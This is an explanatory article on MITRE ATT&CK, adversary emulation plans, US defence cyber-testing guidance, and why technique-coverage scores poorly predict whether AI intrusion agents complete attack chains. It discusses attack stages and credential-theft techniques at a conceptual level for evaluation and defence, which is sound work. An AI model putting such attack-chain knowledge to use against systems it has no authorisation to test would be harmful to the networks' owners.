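# Adversary emulation and MITRE technique coverage as a score for AI intrusion agents

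## What an attack technique, an emulation plan and a coverage score are

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of what attackers do to break into computer networks and what they do once inside. MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, maintains it, drawing mainly on published reports of real intrusions. The catalogue is a matrix in which each column is a goal an attacker may have, such as moving from one machine to another, and the cells under it name the known ways of achieving that goal. Security teams use these names as a common vocabulary, so an analyst who reports that an intruder used Valid Accounts (working logins, stolen or otherwise obtained) can expect a colleague at another company to understand the term.

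In adversary emulation, testers string techniques together to imitate a known attacker. A coverage score is the share of techniques on a list that a security product detects or an attacking program carries out. US defence testers, evaluators of security products and researchers who test AI systems on hacking tasks all use this vocabulary of techniques, for different purposes. Whether a coverage score measures skill depends a good deal on what a technique is and how the evaluator counts them.

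### Tactic, technique, sub-technique, procedure

Checking whether a computer can reach the internet is harmless in itself, and anyone with a bad connection does it. An intruder runs the same check, often to find out whether the machine he has taken over can contact the servers he controls.

ATT&CK describes this act at four levels. The tactic is the attacker's reason for acting, here Discovery, or learning about the surroundings. The technique is a general way to serve that purpose, here System Network Configuration Discovery (T1016). MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* summarises the tactic as "why" and the technique as "how". A sub-technique describes the behaviour more narrowly, and Internet Connection Discovery (T1016.001) is one of two under T1016. A procedure is the specific way in which a specific attacker did it. MITRE's *System Network Configuration Discovery* (2021) lists 26 procedures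 for the internet check, from eleven named groups, two campaigns and thirteen pieces of software. The espionage group Turla traced the route to an outside address with a standard network utility, while the malware QakBot can measure the download speed, and both are labelled T1016.001.

The levels nest less neatly than the example suggests. A sub-technique has exactly one parent technique, but a technique can belong to several tactics, and a single procedure can span several techniques. *MITRE ATT&CK*, the catalogue's design paper (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, revised in 2020), gives the case of malware that communicates with its operator over ordinary web traffic on an unusual port. That behaviour gets two labels, one for the port and one for the web protocol, so the number of labels in a report is not the number of things the attacker did.

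### Where the catalogue came from

ATT&CK grew out of a detection experiment. From 2010 MITRE ran a research environment named FMX inside a working part of its own corporate network, where staff could deploy sensors and test ideas for catching intruders. They assumed that the attacker had already got in. In periodic exercises, one team imitated an adversary and another hunted for it in the recorded data. Strom and colleagues recount that the main measure was how well the defenders detected documented adversary behaviour, so the teams needed a list of that behaviour. They drew up the first version in September 2013, for Windows networks. The attacking team wrote its scenarios from the list, and the defending team used it to measure progress.

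Defenders therefore first used the count of techniques to measure their own progress. Its use as a score for attackers came later, and the catalogue's makers did not design it for that.

MITRE published the catalogue in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. It added macOS and Linux in 2017, cloud systems in 2019, and separate matrices for mobile devices and industrial control systems. It added sub-techniques in 2020 because some techniques had become very broad while others described one narrow behaviour, and the matrix had grown too large to read.

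The curators add a technique to the matrix mostly on evidence that attackers use it. They rely on public incident reports and threat intelligence, and do not base the intelligence they record on leaked or classified material. Strom and colleagues distinguish behaviour that public sources report in real attacks, behaviour that only non-public sources report although the method itself is public knowledge, and behaviour that attackers probably use but nobody can document well. The curators may also include published offensive research with no known use by attackers, since attackers often adopt such work. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, so the matrix mostly records behaviour that people have noticed and written up.

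The curators also decide how much each cell covers. SQL injection, in which an attacker feeds a website input that its database wrongly runs as code, is among the most common weaknesses on the web, but it isn't a separate technique. Strom and colleagues explain that it belongs inside Exploit Public-Facing Application, because defenders detect and prevent its variants in much the same way. Process Injection, which hides malicious code inside a legitimate running program, has its own entry and several sub-techniques. One question the curators ask is whether defenders would treat the behaviour separately. This is sensible for a defender's catalogue, but it makes the boundaries between cells depend on what is useful to defenders, so an agent that has mastered twenty kinds of SQL injection has filled one cell.

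The current release of ATT&CK is version 20, of 13 October 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the Enterprise matrix, which covers ordinary corporate networks and cloud services, holds 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, with records on 178 attacker groups. The mobile and industrial matrices have 78 techniques each. The additions include AI-related techniques and a campaign record for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

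MITRE updates the catalogue about twice a year, which changes the totals used to calculate coverage. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April 2026, that month's release split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. SCYTHE, a security company, put the Enterprise matrix at 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques after the release, and warned that every coverage map with a Defense Evasion column needed redrawing. An increase of five techniques in half a year is small, but without a version number, readers can't tell which total a coverage figure uses.

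### What the matrix leaves out

The tactics in the matrix have no order, and a single intrusion need not include all of them, because the attacker's purposes change as the operation goes on. An intruder may return to Discovery on every new machine and never use half of the other tactics. A first-time reader will probably still read the matrix from left to right as a sequence, partly because MITRE usually prints early purposes such as reconnaissance on the left and damage on the right. MITRE contrasts the matrix with the Cyber Kill Chain, an older model from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, which does have ordered phases.

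The matrix also has no scale of difficulty. Strom and colleagues list the fields of a technique's record, including its name and ID, the tactics it serves, the platforms it works on, the permissions it requires and the ways to detect it, but no field rates how hard the technique is to carry out. Pre-OS Boot, in which the attacker plants code that runs before the operating system starts, takes far more work than checking an internet connection, which takes one utility that comes with nearly every computer. A count of techniques gives both the same weight.

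Techniques also have no weights. The number of recorded procedures under a technique gives some idea of how often attackers use it, though that number also depends on what investigators look for and publish. It does not show how much the technique contributed to any attack.

The ATT&CK matrix has no links between cells to show that one technique needs another's result. Strom and colleagues claim that ATT&CK conveys "relationships and dependencies between adversarial actions", and this is true in a loose sense, because somebody who knows that Credential Access means stealing logins can see why it might come before a move to another machine. To show these links, MITRE's researchers had to build a separate tool, Attack Flow. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which MITRE runs with large companies as members, maintains the tool and describes it in its *Blog Posts* as a way to turn incident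 evidence into connected flows.

### Emulation, red teaming and penetration testing

People attack systems to test them in several ways, and in practice they use the names for these tests loosely. In a penetration test, a client hires testers to find and exploit weaknesses in an agreed set of systems within an agreed time. The testers use whatever methods work, and the client gets a list of weaknesses to fix.

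Strom and colleagues define red teaming as taking an attacker's mindset, without relying on known threat intelligence, to reach an operation's end goal undetected and show what a successful breach would do to the organisation. They define adversary emulation as reproducing how specific adversaries operate, based on intelligence about them, to check whether the organisation detects or blocks the activity at each point where it could.

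Red teaming and adversary emulation differ when a tester finds a shortcut, such as an administrator's password in an open folder. A red team uses it, but a team emulating an attacker who never works that way should leave it alone, because the client wants to know how its defences fare against that attacker's behaviour. The same distinction applies to tests of AI agents. An agent that follows a plan shows that it can carry out the steps it was given, while an agent given only an objective also has to find the steps.

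### The anatomy of an emulation plan

In September 2020 the Center opened a public library of emulation plans. The first plan covered FIN6, a criminal group. MITRE's *Center for Threat-Informed Defense Releases FIN6 Adversary Emulation Plan* estimates that the group had stolen $400 million through payment card data. The Center later added plans for Sandworm, OilRig, Turla and other groups. The FIN6 plan is a good example because its parts are easy to tell apart.

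An emulation plan begins with an intelligence summary. For *FIN6 Adversary Emulation*, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense used 15 public sources to describe the group's motives, its targets (mostly payment systems in shops and hotels, since at least 2015) and its habitual behaviour, and mapped each behaviour to an ATT&CK label. Although FIN6 is well documented, a few of the behaviours were missing from ATT&CK's own profile of the group, and the Center passed them to the ATT&CK team for review.

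The sources also determine the plan's scope, which is one named group and the techniques and software that the evidence ties to it. The operations flow then chains the techniques in the order FIN6 commonly uses them. The plan has two phases. In phase one, the testers gain access, establish themselves in the network and exfiltrate useful data, including credentials. Phase two is the attack's actual objective, for which the plan has three alternatives, all modelled on things FIN6 has done. The plan combines behavior from many operations rather than replaying one breach.

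The individual steps come below the flow. The Center wrote two versions of them, one for people and one in a structured format that software can read, and linked the matching steps. Technique labels appear throughout the document, starting with the summary. A licence note restricts use to testers with explicit prior authorisation.

The plan adds an order of steps to the ATT&CK matrix, and that order comes from the intelligence work. The technique labels are ATT&CK's, and a tester could have copied them from the group's profile.

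A tester can also run the steps of an emulation plan separately. MITRE's programme for testing security products, ATT&CK Evaluations, publishes plans that can be run from end to end or as individual tests, according to its library overview. Its *Snake Scenario*, which imitates Turla, describes a nine-step version in which each step builds on the one before. The evaluators used this version in a test with all protective tools switched off, so that the attack could run to its end. For a second test, they cut the same material into six separate pieces. Someone has to prepare the starting conditions for each piece, whereas in the nine-step version the earlier steps create them. The technique labels don't show which version a team ran.

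### Coverage as a fraction

Technique coverage is the share of a stated list of techniques that a tool detects or an agent carries out. If *L* is the list and *D* the set of techniques that the agent has demonstrated, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|D \cap L|}{|L|}$$

The formula is simple, and the score's meaning depends almost entirely on the choice of *L* and the rule for admitting a technique to *D*.

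A hypothetical agent has carried out 40 different Enterprise techniques and 30 sub-techniques within them. The table gives its coverage of four different lists. The last row uses an emulation plan, also hypothetical, that names 25 techniques, 20 of which the agent has carried out.

| List in the denominator | Count | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise techniques, version 20 | 40 of 227 | 17.6% |
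| Enterprise sub-techniques, version 20 | 30 of 479 | 6.3% |
| Techniques and sub-techniques together | 70 of 706 | 9.9% |
| Techniques in one emulation plan | 20 of 25 | 80% |

All four figures are correct, so a developer could choose one to alarm or reassure the public. The whole matrix is an odd target because it includes techniques for platforms that a given test network does not contain. Strom and colleagues consider it unrealistic to cover every technique, and say they never meant the catalogue as a checklist.

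Success also needs a definition, and evaluators may choose different ones. In the internet check, suppose the agent runs the right utility but gets no answer because the test network has no outside connection. An evaluator who looks for the action in the logs will credit the technique, while one who requires a reply will not. A third might read the agent's notes and credit it only if the agent concluded that the machine was cut off, since an intruder runs the check to find out whether the machine is connected. Stricter evaluators could also require that no alarm goes off. I would guess that automated graders tend to use the log check because it takes little effort.

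The number of attempts allowed can change the coverage score as much as the list of techniques does. If an agent has a 20% chance of succeeding at each technique on each try, and the tries are independent, its expected coverage is 20% with one try. With ten tries, if one success is enough to count a technique as covered, its expected coverage is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The higher score may be appropriate if an attacker can retry undetected, but not if the first failure sets off an alarm.

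A cell can be accurately ticked even when the defender detects only some of the ways to perform the technique. In an example from Strom and colleagues, a defender who records every run of a common Windows network utility sees one way of performing System Network Configuration Discovery, the parent of the internet check, but an attacker can get the same details by other means. Feffer (2026) points out in *Beyond the Heatmap* that two organisations can colour the same cell green with very different capabilities, and she proposes measuring coverage within a technique. She and her colleagues at the Center define an "implementation" as a behaviourally distinct way of executing a technique, a level between the technique and the procedure. If a technique has eight known implementations and the defender's rules detect two, its implementation coverage is 2/8. Feffer separates this count from the quality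 of the detection, meaning how hard the signal is to evade and how well it distinguishes attacks from normal activity.

Her fraction does not apply directly to an attacker. A defender has to worry about all eight implementations because the intruder picks which one to use, but the intruder needs only one that works on the target machine. Likewise, each unfilled cell is a possible hole for a defender, but most are routes an attacker had no need to take. But an agent that knows only one implementation will fail wherever that one is unavailable, and a tick earned on a single test machine is no evidence about the other implementations.

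### Agents, scaffolds and chains

An AI intrusion agent is a language model with tools and a scaffold, which evaluators test on breaking into computer systems. The model needs a scaffold, or harness, because on its own it only produces text. The scaffold is the software that runs the model's output as commands, returns the results, keeps notes when the record grows too long, and perhaps divides the work among several copies of the model. Any coverage figure measures the whole agent, so a developer can raise it without changing the model, for instance by adding a ready-made tool for each technique on the list.

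An emulation plan can even be run without an AI model. In *Tinker Turla Soldier Spy*, MITRE Engenuity announced that Caldera, MITRE's automated emulation program, could run both complete Turla plans. On a network prepared for those plans, such a program could reach full coverage of their techniques without making any of the decisions a human intruder would have to make. That coverage would be a poor guide to what happens on a network that nobody prepared.

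Those decisions arise because real intrusions form attack chains, sequences of steps in which each depends on what earlier ones obtained. For example, an intruder signs in with a stolen account, looks around, finds a second set of credentials, uses them to reach a file server, and copies its files. If he misses the second set of credentials, he can't reach the server, even if he is skilled at copying files from one.

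One hypothetical agent has carried out 60 Enterprise techniques, each in its own prepared exercise, for a coverage of 26%. Another has carried out only eight, for a coverage under 4%, but it performed them in sequence to get from an employee's laptop to the file server, using the result of each step in the next. The first agent scores far higher. It may deserve to, since a wide repertoire gives an attacker something else to try when a route closes, and the second agent may know only this network. It is unclear whether coverage tracks the ability to finish an attack.

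## How US defense cyber testing uses MITRE's catalogue

The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, employs professional attackers to test whether its weapons and networks keep working under attack. It publishes much of the guidance these attackers follow, and that guidance is some evidence of how much weight experienced testers give to a list of techniques.

A test team can use ATT&CK in three ways. The team can plan a test by looking up how attackers behave and choosing what to imitate. It can label its actions with technique IDs, so that other people can search and compare the reports. And it can score the test by counting the techniques that worked, or the ones that the defenders caught, and giving the count as the result. The Defense Department's public documents clearly support planning and leave room for labelling. Neither its current manual for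 developmental tests nor its guidebook for operational tests calls for a technique count as a result.

### Developmental and operational tests

Two offices write the guidance for US defense testing. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing, which is meant to find flaws while engineers can still fix them. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing, which checks whether ordinary users can do their jobs with the finished system.

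The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2020) covered developmental and operational testing in six phases. In the four developmental phases, testers worked out the system's security requirements, mapped the places where an attacker could get in, looked for weaknesses in cooperation with the developer, and then attacked the system as an adversary would. The first operational phase was another cooperative search for weaknesses, with penetration testing. In the second, the adversarial assessment, a team attacked the system while its users carried out their missions.

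The developmental testers have since dropped this scheme. In *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience*, Standard (2025), a deputy director in the Pentagon's developmental test office, said "No more six phases" when she presented version 3 of the developmental guidebook, which the department published in June 2025. The new process is a loop of planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting, which testers repeat as engineers fix what they find.

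The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), also known as Manual 5000.103, prescribes procedures, whereas a guidebook gives advice. The manual took effect on 25 February 2026 and applies to all of the department's systems, from early prototypes to modified equipment already in service. The guidebook has also been updated, as the change record in the department's *DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) refers to a version 3.1 by 5 March 2026.

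### Planning a test

The clearest mention of ATT&CK is in DOT&E's *Cyber Operational Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (version 1.0, 31 January 2025), which lists it as a resource for testers to review in preparation. A team can read the profiles of a few attacker groups, pick out the behaviour that fits the system under test, and ignore the rest of the matrix without breaking any rule.

Older guidance for developmental testing relied on the Cyber Kill Chain rather than ATT&CK. The 2020 guidebook has figures of the Kill Chain and of "threat vignettes", both in the phase where testers map the attack surface, but no figure or table has ATT&CK in its title. The guidebook's first edition came out in July 2015, two months after MITRE published ATT&CK. The Department of Defense asked readers to send comments on the guidebook to a MITRE address, so MITRE was involved in it. MITRE's involvement in a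 defence document is therefore poor evidence that the document relies on ATT&CK.

Manual 5000.103 does not mention MITRE or ATT&CK in its procedures or in its planning and reporting tables. It refers to attacker behaviour as "tactics, techniques, and procedures" (TTPs), a common term in military and security writing. ATT&CK uses the same three names for its levels, and both ATT&CK and the manual's glossary put tactics at the top. But TTPs are a general category, and testers can take them from any source they trust.

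The Department of War requires test plans to incorporate "all relevant TTPs used by threat actors", as identified from open, commercial and government intelligence. ATT&CK is a convenient source of open intelligence, but it can't be the only source because its entries do not rest on classified material. Testers of a missile or a warship need to know what a particular state could do to that weapon, and that information may exist only in a classified file.

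The manual tells testers to account for the adversary's "most likely and most dangerous courses of action", which is a reason not to read "all relevant TTPs", in the sentence before, as a demand for coverage. A programme office could list the TTPs and work out what fraction its testers had tried, but a course of action is a sequence with an aim. The most dangerous one may need only four techniques, and testing those four in order would then matter more than testing forty others.

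Each programme has a cyber working group of testers, engineers, operators and others. The group must first request a threat analysis from the relevant intelligence organisation and use the latest intelligence product that bears on the system. It also maps the attack surface and identifies the parts of the system that are essential to the mission. This information goes into a mission-based cyber risk assessment, in which people playing attackers and defenders work through attacks on paper with operators and design engineers. The Cyber Table Top is one method for this. The assessment produces detailed attack scenarios, a ranking of possible vulnerabilities and recommendations for testing. The Department of War says it should "Inform, and not limit, future testing".

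The department starts with a system and its mission and then looks for attackers who could harm them, whereas an emulation plan from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense starts with one attacker. Manual 5000.103 uses the word "emulation" mostly in connection with modelling and simulation, where testers may use "Emulation of adversary capabilities" to study effects on connected systems. Capabilities are what an attacker could do, which may be more than anyone has seen a named group do. The manual's procedures do not include MITRE's published emulation plans, though a test team could use one as a source, like any good incident report.

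### An invented emergency system

The standard illustrates the planning with a fictional system for emergency services. A cloud service holds the data, a gateway in each vehicle passes messages, and staff use remote terminals. The system's three missions are communication, vehicle fleet management, and emergency response management.

In the invented intelligence assessment, adversaries want to get into cloud systems and already hold stolen credentials and sensitive information about the one being tested. They have compromised similar systems through the CAN bus, the internal network that connects a vehicle's electronic parts, and are skilled at attacking suppliers. From this, the planners set four test priorities: compromising the cloud infrastructure, exploiting the CAN bus, manipulating network traffic, and compromising the supply chain.

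Supply Chain Compromise is an ATT&CK technique, and using stolen cloud credentials would fall under Valid Accounts. The CAN bus fits less well, because no ATT&CK matrix is devoted to vehicles. A team that planned only from the Enterprise matrix could overlook the route that most worries the fictional analysts.

The planners then give each way into the system two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how feasible an attack is and one for how capable the adversary is.

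| Way in | Technical rating | Threat rating | Reason for the technical rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's CAN bus, through the gateway | 4 | 5 | The bus cannot authenticate or check what comes in, but the attacker needs physical access or sophisticated remote methods |
| USB port on the terminal | 1 | 4 | Administrators have disabled the ports and filled them with epoxy |
| Supplier of the gateway | 5 | 5 | Test agencies have already carried out such attacks |

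The USB row shows how planning a test differs from counting the techniques covered. ATT&CK has a technique for attacks through portable drives, Replication Through Removable Media, and the adversary in the example is good at it. Someone trying to fill in the matrix would want it tested, but a planner with limited time can check the epoxy and spend the week on the gateway, where a successful attack would do more harm.

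In one of the resulting scenarios, an attacker cuts the navigation data flowing from the gateway to the terminal, so dispatchers can no longer see where their vehicles are. Standard's example rates the impact as high because the fleet mission depends on that data. The further test priorities include how the system behaves when it is compromised, whether it can switch to a backup, and how it recovers. These are properties of the defended system rather than attack techniques, and testers observe them by attacking it.

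### Whether the attack has to run as a chain

Manual 5000.103 lists 26 types of developmental test, from bug bounties, in which outsiders look for flaws, to reverse engineering. The list doesn't include adversary emulation by name. The closest entry to running a complete emulation plan is "Cyberspace Kill Chain Testing", in which testers follow a planned scenario through the stages of an attack to create a planned effect. Penetration testing, purple team testing (in which attackers and defenders share what they know) and threat hunting are separate entries.

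The Department of War allows testers to divide an attack into separate events, rather than run it from end to end, when completing it on the real system would be too dangerous. An attack that could disable an aircraft's controls in flight is one example. Testers may fill gaps with simulation and software test results, but they must still collect the data needed to evaluate the system "as if the data were derived from a single, unified test event".

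Separate tests show that an attacker could complete a whole attack only if each test starts with the access gained in the one before. Suppose one team testing the emergency system breaks into the gateway through the CAN bus in a laboratory on Monday. On Thursday, another team starts from a compromised gateway and cuts off the navigation data. If Monday's team gained only limited rights on the gateway and Thursday's team began with full control, nobody has tested the step from limited rights to full control, though a list of the techniques used on both days would look complete.

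MITRE's evaluators had to prepare such starting points when they split up their Snake Scenario. Defence testers call one version of this preparation a "white card", in which the people who control the test tell the attackers to assume that a step has worked, so that the test can move on. White cards save time and let testers study the later stages of an attack that stalls early, but a granted step is not evidence that an attacker could complete it. The department requires testers to record white cards for each attack scenario, which lets later readers tell which steps the team completed and which it was granted.

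Plans must also define how freely the test team may move within the system and adapt to what it finds, within safety and legal limits. The department's testers have more freedom in this respect than a team that must follow an emulation plan. If the testers depart from the approved plan, they must record the new conditions and their reasons.

Developmental tests are a weaker guide to an attacker's chances than their realism might suggest. The Department of War wants testers to collaborate when they use adversarial tactics, because test periods are short. A real attacker gets no help from the developer, though he may have much more time. The manual therefore states that developmental testing does not replace operational testing, where the adversarial assessment is closer to a real attacker's situation.

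### Labelling the results

The manual requires a test report to describe each attack scenario, including the adversarial techniques, the evidence that they succeeded and their impact. The Department of War does not prescribe a scheme for naming the techniques. A team could organise this information with ATT&CK IDs, which many readers would appreciate, but a plain description also meets the requirement.

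The manual expects testers to identify the traces that attack behaviour leaves, so that operators and defenders can watch for a weakness that engineers cannot remove. If reports used common technique names, a defender could search fifty of them for one technique and find the traces that other teams recorded, instead of reading them all.

Technique labels would not be enough by themselves. In the emergency system, an attacker could get in through the supplier of the gateway or the supplier of the terminal, and either would be labeled Supply Chain Compromise. But a tampered gateway could cut off a vehicle's communications, while a tampered terminal might affect only one dispatcher. The commander deciding whether to field the system needs to know which of the two happened, how long it lasted, and whether anybody noticed.

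### Scoring the outcome

DOT&E's operational guidebook requires data on attack vectors, detection, response and mission effects, but not a coverage figure. The developmental manual is similar. Testers report which actions the defences prevented and how, which actions got through, how well the defenders detected and contained them, and how far the system recovered. They also report the measured, observed, anticipated or estimated effect on operations.

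Manual 5000.103 uses "coverage" for a system's requirements and attack surface rather than for MITRE's techniques. The Department of War tells planners to vary their test types to cover security and resilience requirements, and a vulnerability assessment should cover the full attack surface and its interfaces. Planners must also link each technical requirement to a test event and to the decision that the event informs. A program manager could therefore calculate a coverage score as the share of requirements tested, with techniques serving only as means of testing them.

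One of Standard's requirements for the emergency system is that it should keep its mission capability when attackers have compromised it. If testers tried 40 techniques on it and the defences stopped 38, the defenders would have a rate of 95%. If one of the remaining two cut off the navigation data and dispatchers lost their vehicles for six hours, the system would have failed the requirement. The reverse can happen as well. Attackers might get 30 of the 40 techniques to work on office computers and never reach anything that the dispatchers depend on. (All these numbers are hypothetical.)

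At the end of an acceptance test, the test team recommends whether the department should accept a product or return it to the developer. A vulnerability that puts the mission or safety at risk can be reason enough to return it. An average over techniques would dilute that vulnerability with many blocked attacks that didn't matter.

The Department of War also prohibits testers from leaving out a component or changing the plan because they know that the component will fail. Any score that depends on a choice of test items needs a rule like this. Technique coverage is particularly vulnerable to selective testing, as the hypothetical agent with four different scores showed.

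Mission outcomes also have weaknesses as a measure. They depend on which operators and defenders were on duty, and a programme may get only one or two full tests, so luck plays a part. It is also hard to compare a frigate with a payroll system by mission outcome, whereas the same list of techniques might apply to the office networks of both. Counting techniques is a reasonable way to track a hundred networks from month to month, as long as the list and the pass rule stay the same.

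The department uses an attacking team to test a defended system, whereas evaluators of AI intrusion agents use a fixed network to test the attacker. The department's documents therefore can't supply a ready-made score for an agent. Manual 5000.103 lists AI among the things to examine, but it covers attacks on AI, such as poisoned training data and the theft of models. An evaluator could still borrow the way the department's testers report, with separate records of the attacker's objective, the steps that controllers granted and the effect on the target.

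### Continuous emulation and the limits of the red teams

The department comes closest to technique-by-technique testing in its everyday network defence. The security company AttackIQ says the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's shared network infrastructure, has chosen its platform for continuous emulation across defence networks. Such platforms repeatedly run controlled versions of attack techniques on working machines and record whether the security tools blocked or reported each one. If a software update breaks a detection rule, the next run can reveal it, probably much sooner than a human red team that visits once a year.

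Such a product produces a coverage figure with little extra work, since every run ends in a list of techniques and results. The figure describes the security tools and is most useful for comparing the same network over time, because the list and the tests can stay the same between runs. The company's account is weak evidence of how DISA uses the figure, and the purchase does not show whether managers treat it as a result or as a list of things to repair. In either case, the figure does not score attackers, because the platform, like Caldera, makes none of an intruder's decisions.

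*Cybertest and Evaluation of Defensive Cyberoperations in the U.S. Army* (Williams, Friar and colleagues, 2025) lists threat emulation and penetration testing as separate activities in the Army's defensive cyber testing. This shows that emulation is part of the Army's work, but not that the Army takes its threats from ATT&CK or grades anyone by the number of techniques.

Emulation also depends on the skill of the people doing it. DOT&E has warned in its annual reports of a gap between the department's red teams and the most advanced attackers, and technique labels are a bad way to detect it. A red team that signs in with a guessed password and a foreign intelligence service that quietly uses a stolen account for a year would both be recorded as using Valid Accounts. Manual 5000.103 partly addresses this by requiring testers to report the "threat representation level" of each attack scenario,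 meaning how closely it represented the threat, next to the techniques they used. Readers can then see that a system that withstood a modest imitation of a state attacker might not withstand the state itself.

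## Technique counts against the probability of completing an attack

The Defense Department asks its testers whether an attack affected the mission, which a count of techniques doesn't show. The count would still be a useful proxy if agents with high coverage also tended to complete attacks, and a small calculation shows when they do.

### Two invented agents

Suppose an evaluator tests two hypothetical agents on 20 techniques. Agent A can carry out 18 of them, but each works only half the time. Agent B can carry out eight, all among A's 18, and each works 95% of the time.

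The evaluator allows five tries per technique and counts the technique as covered after one success. A technique that works half the time fails five times in a row with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%, so A has a 96.9% chance of covering each such technique. On average, A covers 17.4 of the 20 techniques, or 87%. B almost always covers its eight techniques and scores 40%.

Now the agents have to steal files from a company in six steps. They must sign in with a stolen account, look around the network, gain administrator rights, collect more credentials, move to the file server and copy the files out. Suppose that exactly one technique works at each step, that both agents have it, and that they get one try. If the steps are independent, the probability of completing the chain is the product of the probabilities of the steps:

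$$P(\text{chain}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_6$$

A completes 1.6% of its runs (0.5⁶) and B completes 73.5% (0.95⁶), about 47 times as many. On a step score, which counts the steps an agent completes along a set chain, A averages about one and B about five.

The evaluator's rule caused part of this reversal by counting a technique that succeeds 50% of the time as fully covered. The rest arises because coverage adds techniques up, while the probability of completing a chain multiplies their success rates. A weak technique therefore lowers coverage only a little, but every weak technique in a chain reduces the chance of completing it. An agent needs 89% reliability at each step for an even chance of completing six steps, and almost 97% for twenty.

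### What breadth is worth

The example is unfair to A because it leaves out 12 of A's 18 techniques. Real networks often allow several ways to complete a step of an attack. An intruder who needs credentials might try Brute Force (guessing passwords), Unsecured Credentials (finding them in files) or OS Credential Dumping (extracting them from the operating system).

Suppose A's 18 techniques give it three alternatives at each of the six steps, and it may try all three. A step then fails only if all three fail, which happens 12.5% of the time, so A completes 0.875⁶, or 44.9%, of its runs. B has one technique for each step and a spare at two of the steps, and it completes 81.0% of its runs.

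| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, one success in five tries | 87% | 40% |
| Six steps, one usable technique at each | 1.6% | 73.5% |
| Six steps, using all alternatives | 44.9% | 81.0% |
| The same, but one step requires a technique that only A has | 25.6% | 0% |

Breadth therefore helps A a great deal, but it is an inefficient way to make up for poor reliability. To overtake B on this network, A would need five alternatives at every step, or 30 techniques in total, compared with B's eight.

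The last row shows the case that most favors counting techniques. If one step requires a technique that B lacks, B never finishes, however often it tries. An evaluator who tests agents on a single network may never see this happen, because that network may not contain such a step. Averaged over many networks, B completes attacks more often than A until about 59% of the networks contain such a step.

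The comparison also depends on how many networks the attacker is willing to try. With a 1.6% chance on each network, A would have an even chance of at least one success after about 44 networks. That may suit a criminal who doesn't care who the victim is and spends little on each attempt. A spy who wants one ministry's files would be much better off with B, unless B gets stuck on that ministry's network.

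### Where the independence assumption fails

Multiplying the six probabilities assumes that success at one step does not change the odds at the next. It often does, if only because some networks are easier than others. Suppose A's techniques work 80% of the time on easy networks and 20% of the time on hard ones, and the evaluator uses equal numbers of both. A's average is still 50%, but with one technique per step it completes 13.1% of the chains, about eight times as many as before, because its successes cluster on the easy networks. An evaluator who records only the average for each technique would miss this difference.

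Clustering can also remove the benefit of having alternatives. If A's three ways of collecting credentials all depend on the same unpatched software, they all fail whenever the machine is patched, so the step's overall probability of success stays at 50% instead of rising to 87.5%. They add three techniques to the coverage score either way.

When each step has only one technique, B completes the chain more often than A, however the step failures are correlated. Each of B's six steps fails 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 30%, and B completes at least 70% of its runs. A completes at most 50%, because it cannot complete the chain more often than its least reliable step succeeds. This guarantee no longer holds once A can use its alternative techniques.

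Retries help A more than B. If both agents can make five independent, undetected tries at each step, A completes 82.7% of its runs and B nearly all of them. The evaluator's rule of one success in five tries then fairly describes the attacker's situation. But the tries are rarely independent, because a technique that failed against a patched machine will fail there again.

Defenders may also notice failed attempts. Suppose each failure has a 30% chance of raising an alarm that ends the attack. With all the alternatives available, A's completion rate falls from 44.9% to 15.9%, while B's falls only from 81.0% to 78.7%, because B fails less often. If every failure ends the attack, the alternatives don't help, and the completion rates return to 1.6% for A and 73.5% for B.

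The most serious difficulty is that a step can succeed and still make the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose that B's search of the network counts as a success once it finds the file server, but half the time it misses the name of the account that can open it. Moving to the server works 95% of the time with the name and 60% without it. B's rate on the simple chain then drops from 73.5% to 60.0%, although every technique in it would still pass the original test. An agent tested on a separate piece of an attack, like those of MITRE's Snake Scenario, always starts with everything it needs. This effect is therefore likely to make a probability calculated from isolated tests too high.

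### Stricter ticks and weighted ticks

An obvious fix is to require more than one success. If the evaluator requires four successes in five tries, a technique that succeeds 50% of the time passes with probability 18.8%, and one that succeeds 95% of the time passes with probability 97.7%. A's expected coverage falls to 17% and B's only to 39%, so the score now ranks the agents in the same order as their probabilities of completing the simple chain.

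Five tries are too few to show that a technique works reliably. If four successes count as a pass, a technique that works half the time still passes in nearly one test in five. To have 95% confidence that a technique works at least 95% of the time, an evaluator would need 59 successes in a row, which is 1,180 runs for a list of 20 techniques. The right threshold also depends on whether the attacker can retry undetected, which evaluators seldom know in advance. If evaluators published the number of successes and tries for each technique, readers could apply their own threshold.

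The evaluator could also give techniques different weights. If *x* is 1 for a covered technique and 0 for any other, and *w* is its weight, then

$$\text{weighted coverage} = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Weighting by tactic gives each column of the matrix the same influence, so an agent can't earn a high score from one crowded column. A table in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, by Cisco researchers Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), shows that this may change little. They wrote 100 questions that an attacker might ask an AI assistant and labelled them with ATT&CK techniques. The table lists 457 entries for Defense Evasion, to which 23 of the questions apply, and 66 for Lateral Movement, to which none apply. None apply to Initial Access or Resource Development either.

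Adding up the twelve tactics in the table gives 6.5% coverage, and averaging them with equal weight gives 6.2%. Neither figure shows that the questions miss three tactics completely, including the one for how an attacker gets in. The percentages also tend to overstate coverage, because they divide prompts by techniques, so two prompts about the same technique would count twice. The table shows what the questions cover and does not score a model, but a weighted score for an agent could also fail to show that a tactic has no coverage.

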